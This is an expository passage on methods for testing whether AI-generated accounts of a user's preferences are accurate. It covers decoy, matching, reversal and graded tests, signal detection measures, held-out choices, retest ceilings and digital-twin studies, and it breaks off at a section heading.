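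The researchers measured how close participants felt to the chatbot, how much they relied on it, how much they told it about themselves, whom they were comfortable asking for advice, and whether they regretted what they had shared. They didn't measure whether participants came to resemble the persona or changed what they wanted from their relationships, so the study can't show whether an account changes the preferences it describes.

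Its results are still a reason not to assume that personalisation is powerful. Participants in all three groups, including the one without personalisation, felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by. The two personalised groups were initially less inclined to take its advice than the group without personalisation. In the group with summaries, memory can't have been the cause, because there was nothing to remember in the first session, but the personalised chatbots also had different instructions. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which tailoring political arguments to the individual had only a small effect on persuasion.

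### From no opinion to a settled preference

Approving an account can change a preference only if the user already had one. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences when asked, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had found some of the best-known evidence for this in 1971. They showed that people may choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet name a higher price for the chance at the large one when they evaluate the two separately.

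An AI system with data on her choices would write that she avoids long shots, and one with data on her prices would write that she likes them. Each account would fit its data, and she might well approve either one.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to the ratings that companies use to train chatbots, and argue that these ratings may not reflect genuine preferences. They describe a range from non-attitudes to settled preferences. Non-attitudes are answers from people who have no opinion. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Constructed preferences fall in the middle of the range. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one day and evasive the next. Settled preferences stay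 the same over time and under different wording, predict behaviour, and fit the person's related attitudes.

The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to errors such as careless reading, and one to a genuine preference that was still forming. These numbers don't describe ratings in general, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ones. The classification also depended partly on judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference.

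Ghafouri and colleagues then examined a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The less consistent raters gave harm ratings that averaged about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts. The new labels aren't necessarily better, because people can rate inconsistently and still be sincerely more lenient than others. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve the resulting models.

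What counts as an accurate account depends on where a preference lies along this range. If the woman with the dilemmas has no preference between privacy and recognition, the only accurate account is that she has none. "You value privacy over recognition" is then false when the system writes it, but she may begin to form that preference by saying "yes".

If she constructs her preference from the context, an accurate account has to include the context. She might choose privacy when a story involves her family and recognition when it is about her work. The statement that she values privacy would then be true only some of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts can have a real but weak preference, and an account could describe that too.

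If a user's preference is settled, the account can be right or wrong, and her choices can help to show which. But it is hard to tell whether a preference is settled, because it can apparently be stable until someone interferes with it. The political opinions that Strandberg and colleagues left alone moved by only a point or two in a week, so they would have looked settled in any test that asked people the same question twice. Yet a false record changed many opinions of the same kind. Johansson and colleagues consider the objection that people who change in this way never had a preference, but resist it because it would make many measured preferences meaningless.

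### Help or influence?

Some would say there is nothing wrong with an account that helps a person form a view she keeps on reflection, since friends and teachers influence us all the time. If a friend tells a woman that she always seems happier when nobody makes a fuss of her, she may recognise a pattern she had never put into words, and be glad of it. If she had no view before, there was no earlier preference for the friend to get wrong. Strandberg drew a similarly hopeful lesson from experiments that used false records, telling PsyPost (2018) that people need an invitation "to reason openly".

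Critics reply that when a system writes the view and then asks users to approve it, their approval shows only that the system influenced them. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control while the assistant was supplying their topics. Reflection doesn't solve this if the account also supplied the reasons people reflect on. A streaming service could tell its users that they love the kind of series it owns, and many might come to agree.

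Both sides can be right about the same user, because the system may have done her no harm even if her "yes" is no evidence of what she preferred before. They disagree about whether her approval shows that the account is right for her now, and three conditions help decide that.

The view a person endorses should persist. For faces, the effect of a false record on people's preferences had disappeared after two weeks, so approval on the day would have been a poor guide to what they liked later. But persistence isn't enough, because a view acquired through manipulation can also last.

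The woman's view should also survive counter-arguments. A researcher could give her the best case for seeking recognition and tell her that the sentence about privacy came from a single pair of actions. If she still holds the view and can answer the objections, it no longer depends on the account's authority. Only telling her where the view came from would be a weaker test. In an experiment in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, 22 people made a blind choice between two faces they liked equally, and chance determined the outcome. They rated the "chosen" face higher than before even after learning that their choices had been random.

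The most revealing question is whether a user would have adopted the opposite account as readily. Researchers can't answer this by studying one person, because reading one account could affect how she responds to the other. They would need to measure many people's preferences, tell a random half that they value privacy over recognition and the other half the reverse, and compare the groups' approval and choices some weeks later. They would also need a third group that reads no account, to see what people would have chosen without one.

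Suppose 80 percent of people approve whichever account they get. If those who read the privacy account later choose the private option 70 percent of the time, and those who read the recognition account choose it 40 percent of the time, the account they read made a difference of 30 points. Some may have reflected carefully and be content with their view, but they would have been just as content with its opposite, so their approval gives no reason to prefer one account to the other. If the figures were 70 and 68 percent, the accounts would have had almost no influence, and many people in one group would have agreed to something false.

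The results would favour the defenders if 80 percent approved the privacy account, only 20 percent approved the reverse, and those who approved the privacy account stood by it after hearing the other side. The account might still have made their preference more definite, but they would already have leaned that way.

Such an experiment would have to give some people false accounts of themselves. Researchers would normally tell them the truth afterwards, but the ratings of the randomly chosen faces suggest that this may not fully undo the effect.

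## Can users tell their own account from a false one?

To learn how often people approve false accounts, researchers have to show them some. They can present another user's account as the participant's own, ask participants to pick their own account out of several, secretly reverse one claim in a participant's account, or change the account by increasing amounts.

People can fail to recognize false output even when they see nothing else. In *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018), 12 people wrote about three emotional events while a gauge on the screen supposedly tracked how positive or negative their writing was. The gauge moved at random with each word of more than four letters. The median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". One participant typed "father" and "trust", saw the needle rise both times, and concluded that the algorithm rated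 family and trust as positive. Another excused a poor reading with "I did not give it enough to work with".

The researchers point out that this was a small pilot. Like the experiment with invented investment predictions, it had no genuine version for comparison. A needle that drifts up or down at random will also match a person's general mood about half the time, so some participants may have been right to call it slightly accurate.

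### Another user's account

In a decoy test, each participant reads several accounts that are all supposedly about her, some based on her own data and others, the decoys, on someone else's. The researchers record how often she approves each kind, or how highly she rates it. People would approve both kinds equally often if they said yes only because they were agreeable, trusting or in a hurry, or if every account were vague enough to fit anyone. When they approve their own accounts more often than decoys, none of these factors fully explains their approval.

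*Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* reports a test of this kind with 64 employees of Deezer, a music streaming service. Each participant rated how well 17 profiles, shown in random order, matched their taste. Twelve came from the participant's own listening history and five from other listeners' histories. Yun and colleagues used a related method, mixing in answers written from random and opposite values.

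### Sensitivity and the lean towards "yes"

Suppose users approve 85 percent of their own accounts and 60 percent of decoys. They may find it hard to tell the two apart, or they may say yes too easily. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that every account gives the reader some sense of fit, which varies between accounts but is stronger on average for her own. She says yes when this sense passes a threshold. Approving her own account is a hit, and approving a decoy is a false alarm.

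Sensitivity is the distance between the average sense of fit for her own accounts and for decoys:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

The criterion describes where she puts the threshold:

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.60) is 0.253, z(0.85) is 1.036 and z(0.15) is −1.036. A d′ of 0 means she can't tell the accounts apart at all. She leans towards "yes" if c is negative and towards "no" if it is positive.

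Users who approve 85 percent of their own accounts and 60 percent of decoys have only a modest ability to tell the accounts apart (d′ of about 0.78) and a strong lean towards "yes" (c of about −0.64). If they approved only 15 percent of decoys, d′ would be about 2.07 and c would be 0.

The formulas assume that the sense of fit varies as much for decoys as for genuine accounts, which may not be true. They also need a fair number of judgments from each person. With five decoys, as in the Deezer study, a person's false alarm rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. If she approves none of them, z is minus infinity, so researchers usually add half a response to the counts.

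### Picking one's own account from several

In a matching test, the participant sees her own account beside one or more others and tries to pick the one that is hers. The researchers compare how often people pick correctly with how often they would by guessing. A general readiness to agree can't help her, because she can pick only one account. She also can't rely on the researchers' word, because they don't tell her which account is hers.

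Signal detection theory predicts that when users choose between two accounts, the share of correct picks will be Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The users who approved 60 percent of decoys would still pick their own account 71 percent of the time, while those who approved only 15 percent would do so 93 percent of the time.

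This helps explain how the students in *Science versus the stars* could show a Barnum effect in their ratings and still recognise their own questionnaire results. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2012) reports in *Psychology vs Astrology* that 80 percent of them picked the right summary, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2. The wrong summary belonged to a randomly chosen classmate, so some of the other 20 percent may have been paired with someone very much like themselves.

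A matching test has a drawback for developers, whose users normally see one account at a time. A user who can pick the better of two accounts may still approve the worse one when she sees it alone. She may also pick a mostly wrong account because the alternative is even worse.

### Carlson's astrology test

People can fail a matching test even when the account is valid. In *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (1983), published in *Nature* as *A double-blind test of astrology* (1985), Carlson tested whether people could recognise descriptions of themselves that astrologers had written from their birth charts. A failure would mean little if people couldn't recognise any description of themselves, so he also tested whether they could recognise their own results from the California Personality Inventory, a standard questionnaire with 480 true-or-false items.

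Each volunteer received a graph of their own scores on the questionnaire's 18 scales, two graphs from randomly chosen volunteers, and a guide to what the scores meant. Of 56 people, 44.6 percent picked their own graph as the best match, while guessing would give 33.3 percent. But Carlson also gave the same sets of graphs to 50 other volunteers whose own results weren't among them, and 42.0 percent of them picked the graph of the volunteer the set was made for. People choosing their own graph were therefore hardly better than strangers at identifying the profile that summarised their answers.

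Carlson offered four explanations. The graphs may have been hard to read, or people may have avoided a profile showing traits they didn't want to admit. The scales may measure qualities that people don't easily recognise in themselves. Or people may be unable to recognise accurate descriptions of themselves at all. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these, and Carlson drew no conclusion about astrology from this part of the study.

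The result is also imprecise because the groups were small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the volunteers' advantage over strangers is about −16 to +22 percentage points. The psychologist Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, criticised the small samples and the random choice of alternatives, which often produced sets of similar profiles. He also argued that people can compare two profiles more easily than three. Ertel was defending astrology against Carlson's verdict, but these objections don't depend on whether astrology works. The later result of 80 percent, with a single alternative, fits them well, although that study also used a different questionnaire.

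Carlson knew of no earlier experiment in which people had recognised accurate descriptions of themselves. He seems to have missed the 1979 study by Greene, Harris and Macon, in which senior and graduate students reliably did so. Together, these studies suggest that people can often recognise a valid profile, but that their success depends heavily on its format and the alternatives shown with it. An AI's bar chart of ten values may be as hard to recognise as Carlson's graphs, even if every bar is accurate.

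High sensitivity doesn't prove an account is accurate either. If a memory summary correctly mentions a user's deaf cat and gets nine other things wrong, she will easily tell it from her neighbour's summary. Decoy and matching tests measure whether people can tell accounts apart, and one distinctive detail can be enough for that.

### Reversing one claim

Carlson also asked people to judge the five sections of each astrologer's description separately. They ranked nearly all the sections of their favorite description first. He discarded these judgments because people's overall impression of a description had probably influenced how they judged its sections. A user's overall impression of an AI's account can likewise influence whether they approve each line.

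A reversal test addresses this problem by changing a single claim. The woman with the dilemmas would read her own account with "You value privacy over recognition" secretly changed to "You value recognition over privacy". Researchers would record whether she objects to that line, and how often other people object to the same line when it is unaltered. The rest of the account is still hers, so she can't spot the reversal from her impression of the whole. If people approve the claim about as often in either direction, their approval is not evidence about that preference, even if the rest of the account is excellent. Wu used a similar method on a smaller scale, reversing the record of a single choice between two AI responses.

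The researchers need to know that the original claim was right, because reversing a wrong claim could correct it. They could ask the woman about privacy and recognition some weeks beforehand and reverse the claim only if it matched her answer. This selects for preferences she can state clearly, so she will probably catch reversals more often than she would catch the system's real errors.

Counting users' edits can also miss disagreement. Springer and colleagues describe an earlier study of KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Users hesitated to correct its descriptions even when they disagreed. People may also notice a false line without mentioning it, as Grassi and colleagues found with switched photographs. Asking "Is this true of you?" about every line is therefore better than counting edits.

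### Altering an account by degrees

An AI's account more often contains a few wrong or overstated claims than the exact opposite of the truth, which is rare. In a graded test, researchers prepare several versions of each participant's account, each with more claims reversed than the last, and vary how many reversals different participants see. Each participant should see only one version of her own account, because she could compare two from memory. The researchers plot approval against the number of reversed claims. The table gives invented figures for an account with ten claims and compares each altered version with the original.

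| Claims reversed | People who approve the account | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | – |
| 1 | 83% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 74% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 30% | 1.56 |

If the system typically gets three claims in ten wrong, the relevant d′ is 0.39. A developer who tested only complete opposites would find a d′ of 1.56 and might overestimate how well users catch errors. The graded test shows whether users catch only glaring errors. Users' approval would not depend on the claims if it stayed at 85 percent in every row.

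Researchers can also alter the strength of a single claim. The statements about films in the study by Wojtowicz and colleagues used five verbs, from "love" to "prefer to skip", so researchers could change the verb in "You love emotional depth" one step at a time. Many people would probably accept "like" in place of "love", and it would be useful to know how many would still approve "are indifferent to".

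### Choosing decoys

Random decoys are easy to make, but users can often reject them too easily. A woman who watches Bengali dramas every night needs little self-knowledge to see that a profile about motor racing isn't hers. Results from Spotify show how badly a random profile can fit. In *Textual User Taste*, Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues (2026) had a language model rank five tracks for each user, only one of which the user later played. The model's score was the average of 1 divided by the played track's rank, so a perfect score was 1.

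The model scored 0.776 with the user's own written taste profile, 0.656 with no profile, and only 0.477 with a random user's profile. Putting the five tracks in random order would score about 0.457, so the model did little better than guessing when it had the wrong profile.

Decoys from similar users are harder to reject, but parts of them may be true of the participant. Suppose 30 percent of the decoys accurately describe the people who read them, and people approve 85 percent of accurate descriptions and 50 percent of inaccurate ones. They would then approve about 60 percent of decoys overall. A researcher who counted all of these approvals as mistakes would calculate a d′ of 0.78, but the d′ for inaccurate decoys alone is 1.04.

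Researchers should therefore score every decoy before using it. They can use Spotify's test, with enough of the participant's later choices to give a reliable score for her alone. A decoy that predicts those choices almost as well as her own account isn't false enough to use. Or they can check each of the decoy's claims against answers she gave before the study and count how many are true of her.

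The quality of the decoys can also distort comparisons between people. In the Deezer study, listeners with narrow tastes rated their own profiles especially highly relative to random ones. The researchers suggest that narrow tastes are easier to describe. But a random profile is also less likely to suit someone who listens only to metal than someone who listens to a bit of everything, and lower ratings for the decoys would widen the gap even if the narrow listeners' own profiles were no better.

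Genuine accounts and decoys also have to match in tone, length, flattery and detail, or people can tell them apart without thinking about what they prefer. In the Deezer study, profiles by the language model Llama averaged 638 characters and those by Gemini 396. If all the genuine profiles came from Llama and all the decoys from Gemini, participants might favour the genuine ones just for their length. The simplest safeguard is to have the same model write both, with the same instructions and the same amount of data. Carlson similarly gave the astrologers fixed headings and a length limit, and banned references to people's ages.

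In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026), a language model rated how 20 people communicate at work and overrated their socially desirable traits. If genuine accounts flatter users in this way, reversing them produces insults, which people may reject even when they are accurate. It is safer to reverse claims where the claim and its opposite are both respectable, such as preferring to save money for later rather than enjoy it now.

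Researchers can check for remaining differences using Carlson's method of showing each set of accounts to strangers. If strangers choose the participant's genuine account about as often as she does, her choice isn't evidence that she recognised herself.

### Recognising the words instead of the preference

Suppose a user's account reads "You put loyalty first, as when you drove to Leeds at midnight to fetch your sister". She remembers the drive, so she immediately recognizes the account as hers. She would reject a decoy about somebody else's sailing trip just as quickly. Her d′ would be very high, although she may never have considered whether loyalty comes first for her.

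Many AI accounts contain cues like this. Shang and colleagues' system linked its ratings to excerpts from the person's own conversations. It also wrote replies to workplace situations, and participants preferred replies based on its profiles to replies based on their self-ratings. But only the profile-based replies drew on the excerpts, so participants may have preferred them because the wording was familiar. In the Deezer study, Llama's profiles often included the names of specific artists, and one listener reported preferring profiles with artists' names.

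Researchers can remove most of these cues by having a model paraphrase genuine accounts and decoys into the same plain style, without names, places or anecdotes. The example above would become "You put loyalty to family ahead of your own convenience". If she can still tell her account from the decoys, her success more likely comes from knowing what she prefers.

Paraphrasing also has drawbacks. An artist's name is a cue, but it is also something a music profile should get right. Excerpts also help people check an account. Shang and colleagues' participants used them to find mischaracterisations and sometimes to correct their own self-ratings. An alternative is to keep the anecdote and reverse the conclusion, as in "You find it hard to refuse people, as when you drove to Leeds at midnight". Both versions are equally familiar, so the user has to judge the claim itself.

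People don't always recognise their own words, either. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), 19 Twitter users rated how likely they were to write each of 20 AI-written posts and two real posts from their own timelines. The instructions described all 22 posts as AI-written. The real posts served as attention checks, and the researchers kept 12 of the 19 participants. If they dropped the others for rejecting their own posts, they may have removed some who were paying attention but had forgotten what they wrote or believed the instructions. In a decoy test, these rejections are misses, and excluding them would make people look more sensitive than they are.

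### Showing people false accounts of themselves

Decoy, reversal and graded tests usually involve deception, because people would read differently if they knew what the researchers were measuring. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a related case, a game in which an AI impersonated a real person without the players knowing that an AI was involved. The researchers obtained separate ethics approval to hide this until the end of the session, and a facilitator could stop the game if the AI revealed private information. They asked participants whether they had suspected an AI before explaining the deception from a prepared script. A decoy test also needs to question participants before explaining the deception, so that hindsight doesn't affect their answers.

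Valid consent is harder to get when people don't know what they are agreeing to. Grassi and colleagues asked for consent twice, before the experiment and again after explaining its purpose, and other studies can easily do the same. A participant who dislikes having read a false account of herself can then withdraw her data.

The researchers also have to correct the accounts they altered. Showing a participant each altered line beside the original, together with what she said before the study, is better than a general statement that "some descriptions were inaccurate", which would leave her wondering which ones. The alterations may still affect her after the correction. Researchers can reduce this risk by not altering claims about health, sexuality or close relationships, and by asking participants about the altered preferences again some weeks later.

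Tests inside a real product carry two further risks. If the service learns from approvals, accepting a decoy could change a user's recommendations, so the developer has to keep those responses out of her profile. A decoy taken from another user's account may also contain things he would not want a stranger to read, even without his name on it. Decoys should come from people who have agreed to have their accounts used this way, or from invented users with equally detailed histories.

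### Telling people that some claims are false

Researchers can avoid most of the deception by telling participants that some of the claims are false and asking them to find those claims. This makes participants more suspicious, which raises their criterion. The table shows what would happen to the users with a d′ of 0.78 if the announcement changed only their criterion. As in the earlier examples, half of all accounts are true.

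| Criterion (c) | Approve true accounts | Approve false accounts | Probability of accuracy after a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.64 | 85% | 60% | 59% | 27% |
| 0 | 65% | 35% | 65% | 35% |
| +0.64 | 40% | 15% | 73% | 41% |

The users are no better at telling true accounts from false ones in the bottom row than in the top row. They approve far fewer false accounts, but they also reject most of the true ones, so a "yes" becomes stronger evidence and a "no" becomes weaker. A developer who reported only that the announcement cut false approvals from 60 to 15 percent would wrongly suggest that users had become better judges.

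An announcement can also improve sensitivity, because people looking for errors read more carefully. Vogel's participants missed far fewer switched faces when told to look for them. To separate better detection from a greater readiness to object, researchers also need to know how often each group objected to faces that weren't switched.

It matters how many false claims people expect. If a reader wants to make as few mistakes as possible, her best criterion is

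c = ln(share false / share true) / d′.

A user's best cutoff for approving a claim is 0 when half the claims are false. When one in ten is false and her d′ is 0.78, the cutoff is about −2.8, and she should approve more than 99 percent of both the true and the false claims. Her sense of fit is too weak to outweigh the high share of true claims. Even with a d′ of 2.07, she would approve about half of the false claims at the same error rate. A user who approves nearly everything in a mostly accurate profile may therefore be behaving sensibly, but her approval won't show which claims are wrong.

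Participants may disregard the announcement, however. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants worked faster and better when they thought an AI system was helping them, even though the system was fake and researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly. That study measured task performance, not approval of a description, but it is a reason to ask participants how many false claims they think there are.

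An announced test measures how well people spot errors when they are looking for them, but most chatbot users aren't looking. To find out how often users approve false claims in everyday use, researchers still need participants who don't know which session contains the errors. As a compromise, they could tell volunteers at sign-up that some accounts over the coming months will contain deliberate errors, without saying when. Another group could get a reminder just before reading. If both groups have the same sensitivity (d′) and differ only in their tendency to say yes (c), researchers could measure sensitivity openly and use hidden errors only to measure how readily people say yes in everyday use.

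## What can an account be checked against besides the user's approval?

Decoy tests work only if researchers know which accounts are false, and they can't learn that from the user's reaction. They need other evidence, such as choices that weren't in the system's data, choices that required the user to give something up, a description she wrote beforehand, her answers to the same questions weeks later, or reports from people who know her. Each of these can mislead, but in different ways, so an account that fits several is more likely to be right than an account that fits only one.

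### Held-out choices

An account can be checked against held-out choices, which are choices the system didn't use to produce it. If a system describes a woman's taste in films from 40 of her choices, researchers can count how many of her next 20 choices the description predicts. If she makes those choices before reading the description, politeness and trust can't affect the result, because she doesn't have to judge the description.

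A written account makes no predictions by itself, so researchers give it to a language model and ask which option the person would choose, as in Spotify's test of taste profiles. A short text can work nearly as well as a long one. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 Americans by giving a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person and telling it to answer survey questions as that person would. In a revised version that uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, the model correctly predicted 69.4 percent of people's survey answers from the full transcripts and 68.7 percent from bullet-point summaries.

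The model that reads the account also has its own assumptions about people. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models 816 people's answers to 20 personality questions and had them predict the same people's answers to nine other questionnaires. The models reproduced the pattern of links between traits but exaggerated it. In Gemini 2.5's predictions, the links were about 1.4 times as strong as in the real answers. A model that reads "You worry a lot" may therefore infer too much about how the person copes with stress, and researchers could wrongly blame the account for the error. They could also credit the account with predictions that the model would have made without it. To measure this, they can have the same model predict the choices without the account, as Spotify did.

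The held-out questions also have to cover things the user hasn't already told the system. Park and colleagues dropped 27 of their 177 survey questions because the interview included nearly the same ones. Participants had still stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions in their interviews. A system can predict those answers by finding them in the transcript, so its success on them doesn't show that it can infer a preference.

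### Choices with real consequences

People can sound generous in a survey without giving anything up, so Park and colleagues also had participants play five games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with another player. They scored predictions of these choices on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. Random guesses were off by 0.39 on average, and predictions that everyone would make the average choice were off by 0.28. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

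The simulations were off by 0.27 to 0.29, no better than predicting the average for everyone, even when given interviews and surveys that helped them predict survey answers. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. An account based on conversations could have the same weakness.

Researchers can add stakes cheaply by telling participants that one of their choices, drawn at random, will be carried out. Morris and colleagues did something similar by making participants watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

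Stakes don't remove other influences, and they can add new ones. A generous person who is behind on the rent may keep all the money in a sharing game. Researchers also can't make many choices real. They can't put the woman who affirmed that she values privacy over recognition through twenty real moral dilemmas. They could ask whether she wants her name printed beside a story she wrote for the study, but that choice matters much less.

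### A description written first

Researchers can ask people to describe their own preferences before showing them the AI's account, so that the account can't influence the description. They can then compare the two claim by claim.

The weakness is that people describe themselves imperfectly. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, the weights people say they give to different considerations typically correlate between 0.40 and 0.70 with the weights their choices reveal. Morris and colleagues found average correlations as high as 0.86 for choices between homes. But about half of the participants in those studies chose based on a single attribute, so they only had to name it to get a near-perfect score. Without the participants who used a single attribute, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and the average for films fell from 0.57 to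 0.52.

The description also has to cover the same topics as the account. Park and colleagues asked participants to write a short paragraph about themselves. Simulations based on these paragraphs predicted 59.7 percent of survey answers, while guessing the most common answer for everyone would have predicted 59.3 percent. The paragraphs may have been accurate, but a few lines about someone's background and personality don't show what they think about gun laws.

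It is better to ask about the specific claims in neutral words, such as "Which matters more to you, privacy or recognition, or does it depend?" Hiding the question among many others should make people less likely to form a view on the spot and stick to it later.

### People who know her

Friends and relatives notice things that a person overlooks or prefers not to admit. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire tested which traits people judge better in themselves and which others judge better. She compared how 165 people behaved in a series of tests with ratings from the people themselves, their friends and strangers. People were the best judges of their own traits related to neuroticism, such as anxiety, while friends were best at judging those related to intellect, such as creativity. All three groups did about equally well on traits related to extraversion.

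Vazire's explanation was that other people can't easily see someone's worries, while the wish to look good distorts how people rate their own desirable qualities. If that also holds for preferences, a friend is a useful check on a claim like "You put fairness before your own interests" but a poor one on "You dread phone calls".

Friends usually know someone in only a few settings. A colleague may describe a woman as reserved while her sister describes her as loud, and both may be right. Participants also tend to nominate friends who like them. The observers in the study by Morris and colleagues were strangers, so the results don't show how well a close friend would judge someone's priorities.

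Friends can be suggestible too, so if a researcher shows a friend the account and asks whether it is right, the friend's "yes" has many of the same problems as the user's. It is safer to ask the friend the same neutral questions as the user, without showing the account. This also avoids revealing the user's profile to someone she knows.

### The retest ceiling

No account can be expected to predict every answer, because people don't always repeat their own. Researchers can measure this by asking the same people the same questions again a few weeks later. Suppose an account predicts 68 percent of people's answers, and people repeat 80 percent of their own. The account then reaches

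68 / 80 = 85 percent

of the retest ceiling. The remaining gap is 12 percentage points, not 32, because people themselves gave a different answer to a fifth of the questions.

Much of the current use of this ratio goes back to a 2024 study by Park and colleagues. Their original simulations predicted 68.85 percent of participants' survey answers, and participants repeated 81.25 percent of their own answers two weeks later, so the researchers reported a relative accuracy of 85 percent. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset with more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 people, has a similar retest figure, 81.72 percent. Simulations built from it scored about 72 percent, or 88 percent of that figure.

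The ceiling is a practical limit, and an account can exceed it. Suppose a woman picks a comedy on a random 80 percent of evenings and a drama on the rest. If researchers ask her on two evenings, her answers will match 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which sets the ceiling. An account that always predicts a comedy will be right 80 percent of the time, or 118 percent of the ceiling. It can exceed the ceiling because its prediction has no noise, whereas her second answer is as noisy as her first.

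Correlations have the same property. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the standard result from test theory that a measure's correlation with the true score behind it equals the square root of its reliability. If people's answers correlate 0.64 with their answers on a retest, a perfect account could correlate 0.80 with either set.

The length of the interval before a retest also matters, because people may remember their answers after ten minutes, and their tastes may have changed after two years. On 108 of 131 survey questions, participants in the study by Park and colleagues were more consistent over two weeks than earlier estimates from surveys repeated over years would suggest. The fairest interval is about as long as the time between writing the account and testing it. A retest can't expose a mistake that people repeat, such as misreading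 a question the same way both times.

### How well would an average person's account do?

An account that contains no information about the individual can still score close to 85 percent of the ceiling, because people agree about many things. Every accuracy figure therefore needs to be compared with how well an account of the average person predicts the same answers.

The revised study by Park and colleagues shows how much difference this makes. The last column of the table gives the share of the distance from the baseline to the retest that each simulation covers:

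(account − baseline) / (retest − baseline).

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted | Share of the retest ceiling | Share of the distance from baseline to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| The person's own short paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
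| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75 percent of the ceiling. In the earlier worked case, an account that predicts 68 percent of answers reaches 85 percent of the ceiling. But if an average person's account predicts 60 percent, the first account closes only 40 percent of the gap between that baseline and the ceiling, which is the most that knowledge of the individual could add. The revised study reports raw accuracy beside the retest figure instead of making the ratio its main result.

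The baseline should suit the error measure. In the money games, a model that the researchers trained on participants' own answers had an average error of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for predicting the mean, even though it gave nearly everyone the same answer. It probably did better because the single guess with the smallest average error is the median, not the mean. A researcher who compared the model only with the mean could wrongly conclude that it had learned how individuals differ.

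### What the digital-twin studies found

A digital twin is a language model that is given detailed data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. Of the methods similar to an AI account, it is the most thoroughly tested, and recent studies have reported unfavorable results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the people whose data make up Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies. They compared these people's answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes, including whether they would share a news article and what they thought of hiring by algorithm.

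The twins scored 74.8 percent, where 100 percent is an exact match and closer answers earn more partial credit. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6 percent, and a model given no information about the person scored 73.4 percent. Even random answers scored 62.9 percent. Giving the model more than 500 answers about a person therefore raised its score by about a point and a half over giving it nothing.

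The full twins did better at telling people apart. Across participants, their answers correlated 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.15 for the demographic twins and 0.08 for the model with no personal data. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can rise when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of answers are off by one point per person, but only the full twins show who feels less in control. Researchers should report both measures, because an account can rank people correctly and still misstate how strongly each person feels.

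Correlations can mislead too if researchers calculate them only within each person, across questions. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), twins scored between 67.8 and 72.0 percent on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. Their within-person correlations were medium to large, but correlations across people on the same question were mostly below 0.30, and no better than chance for about half the tasks. Part of the match within a person can come from views that most people share, as with the value charts in the study by Yun and colleagues.

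A low average error can also hide failures with unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had several older models fill in a personality questionnaire for 125 Facebook users after reading their posts. GPT-4's average error for openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale, lower than the 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Two smaller models had a lower average error than GPT-4, 0.47, without reading any posts. An account is most useful to people whose tastes differ from the average, so a developer should check the results for those people separately.

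The revised study by Park and colleagues is more encouraging. Their simulations given interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 73 percent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 percent of the time. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed with the real person 61 percent of the time and with the generic simulation 75 percent of the time. The newer model may explain part of the difference from Peng and colleagues' results, although Peng and colleagues found little improvement when they tried newer models. The questions probably matter more, because Park and colleagues predicted survey attitudes partly from other survey attitudes, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new situations.

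Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that simulated answers could be shuffled among the participants without changing the average. They found that digital twins often reproduce average results but reveal little about which individuals differ from the average. Spotify's comparison of users' own profiles with random users' profiles applies the same idea to written accounts.

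### Checking each claim automatically

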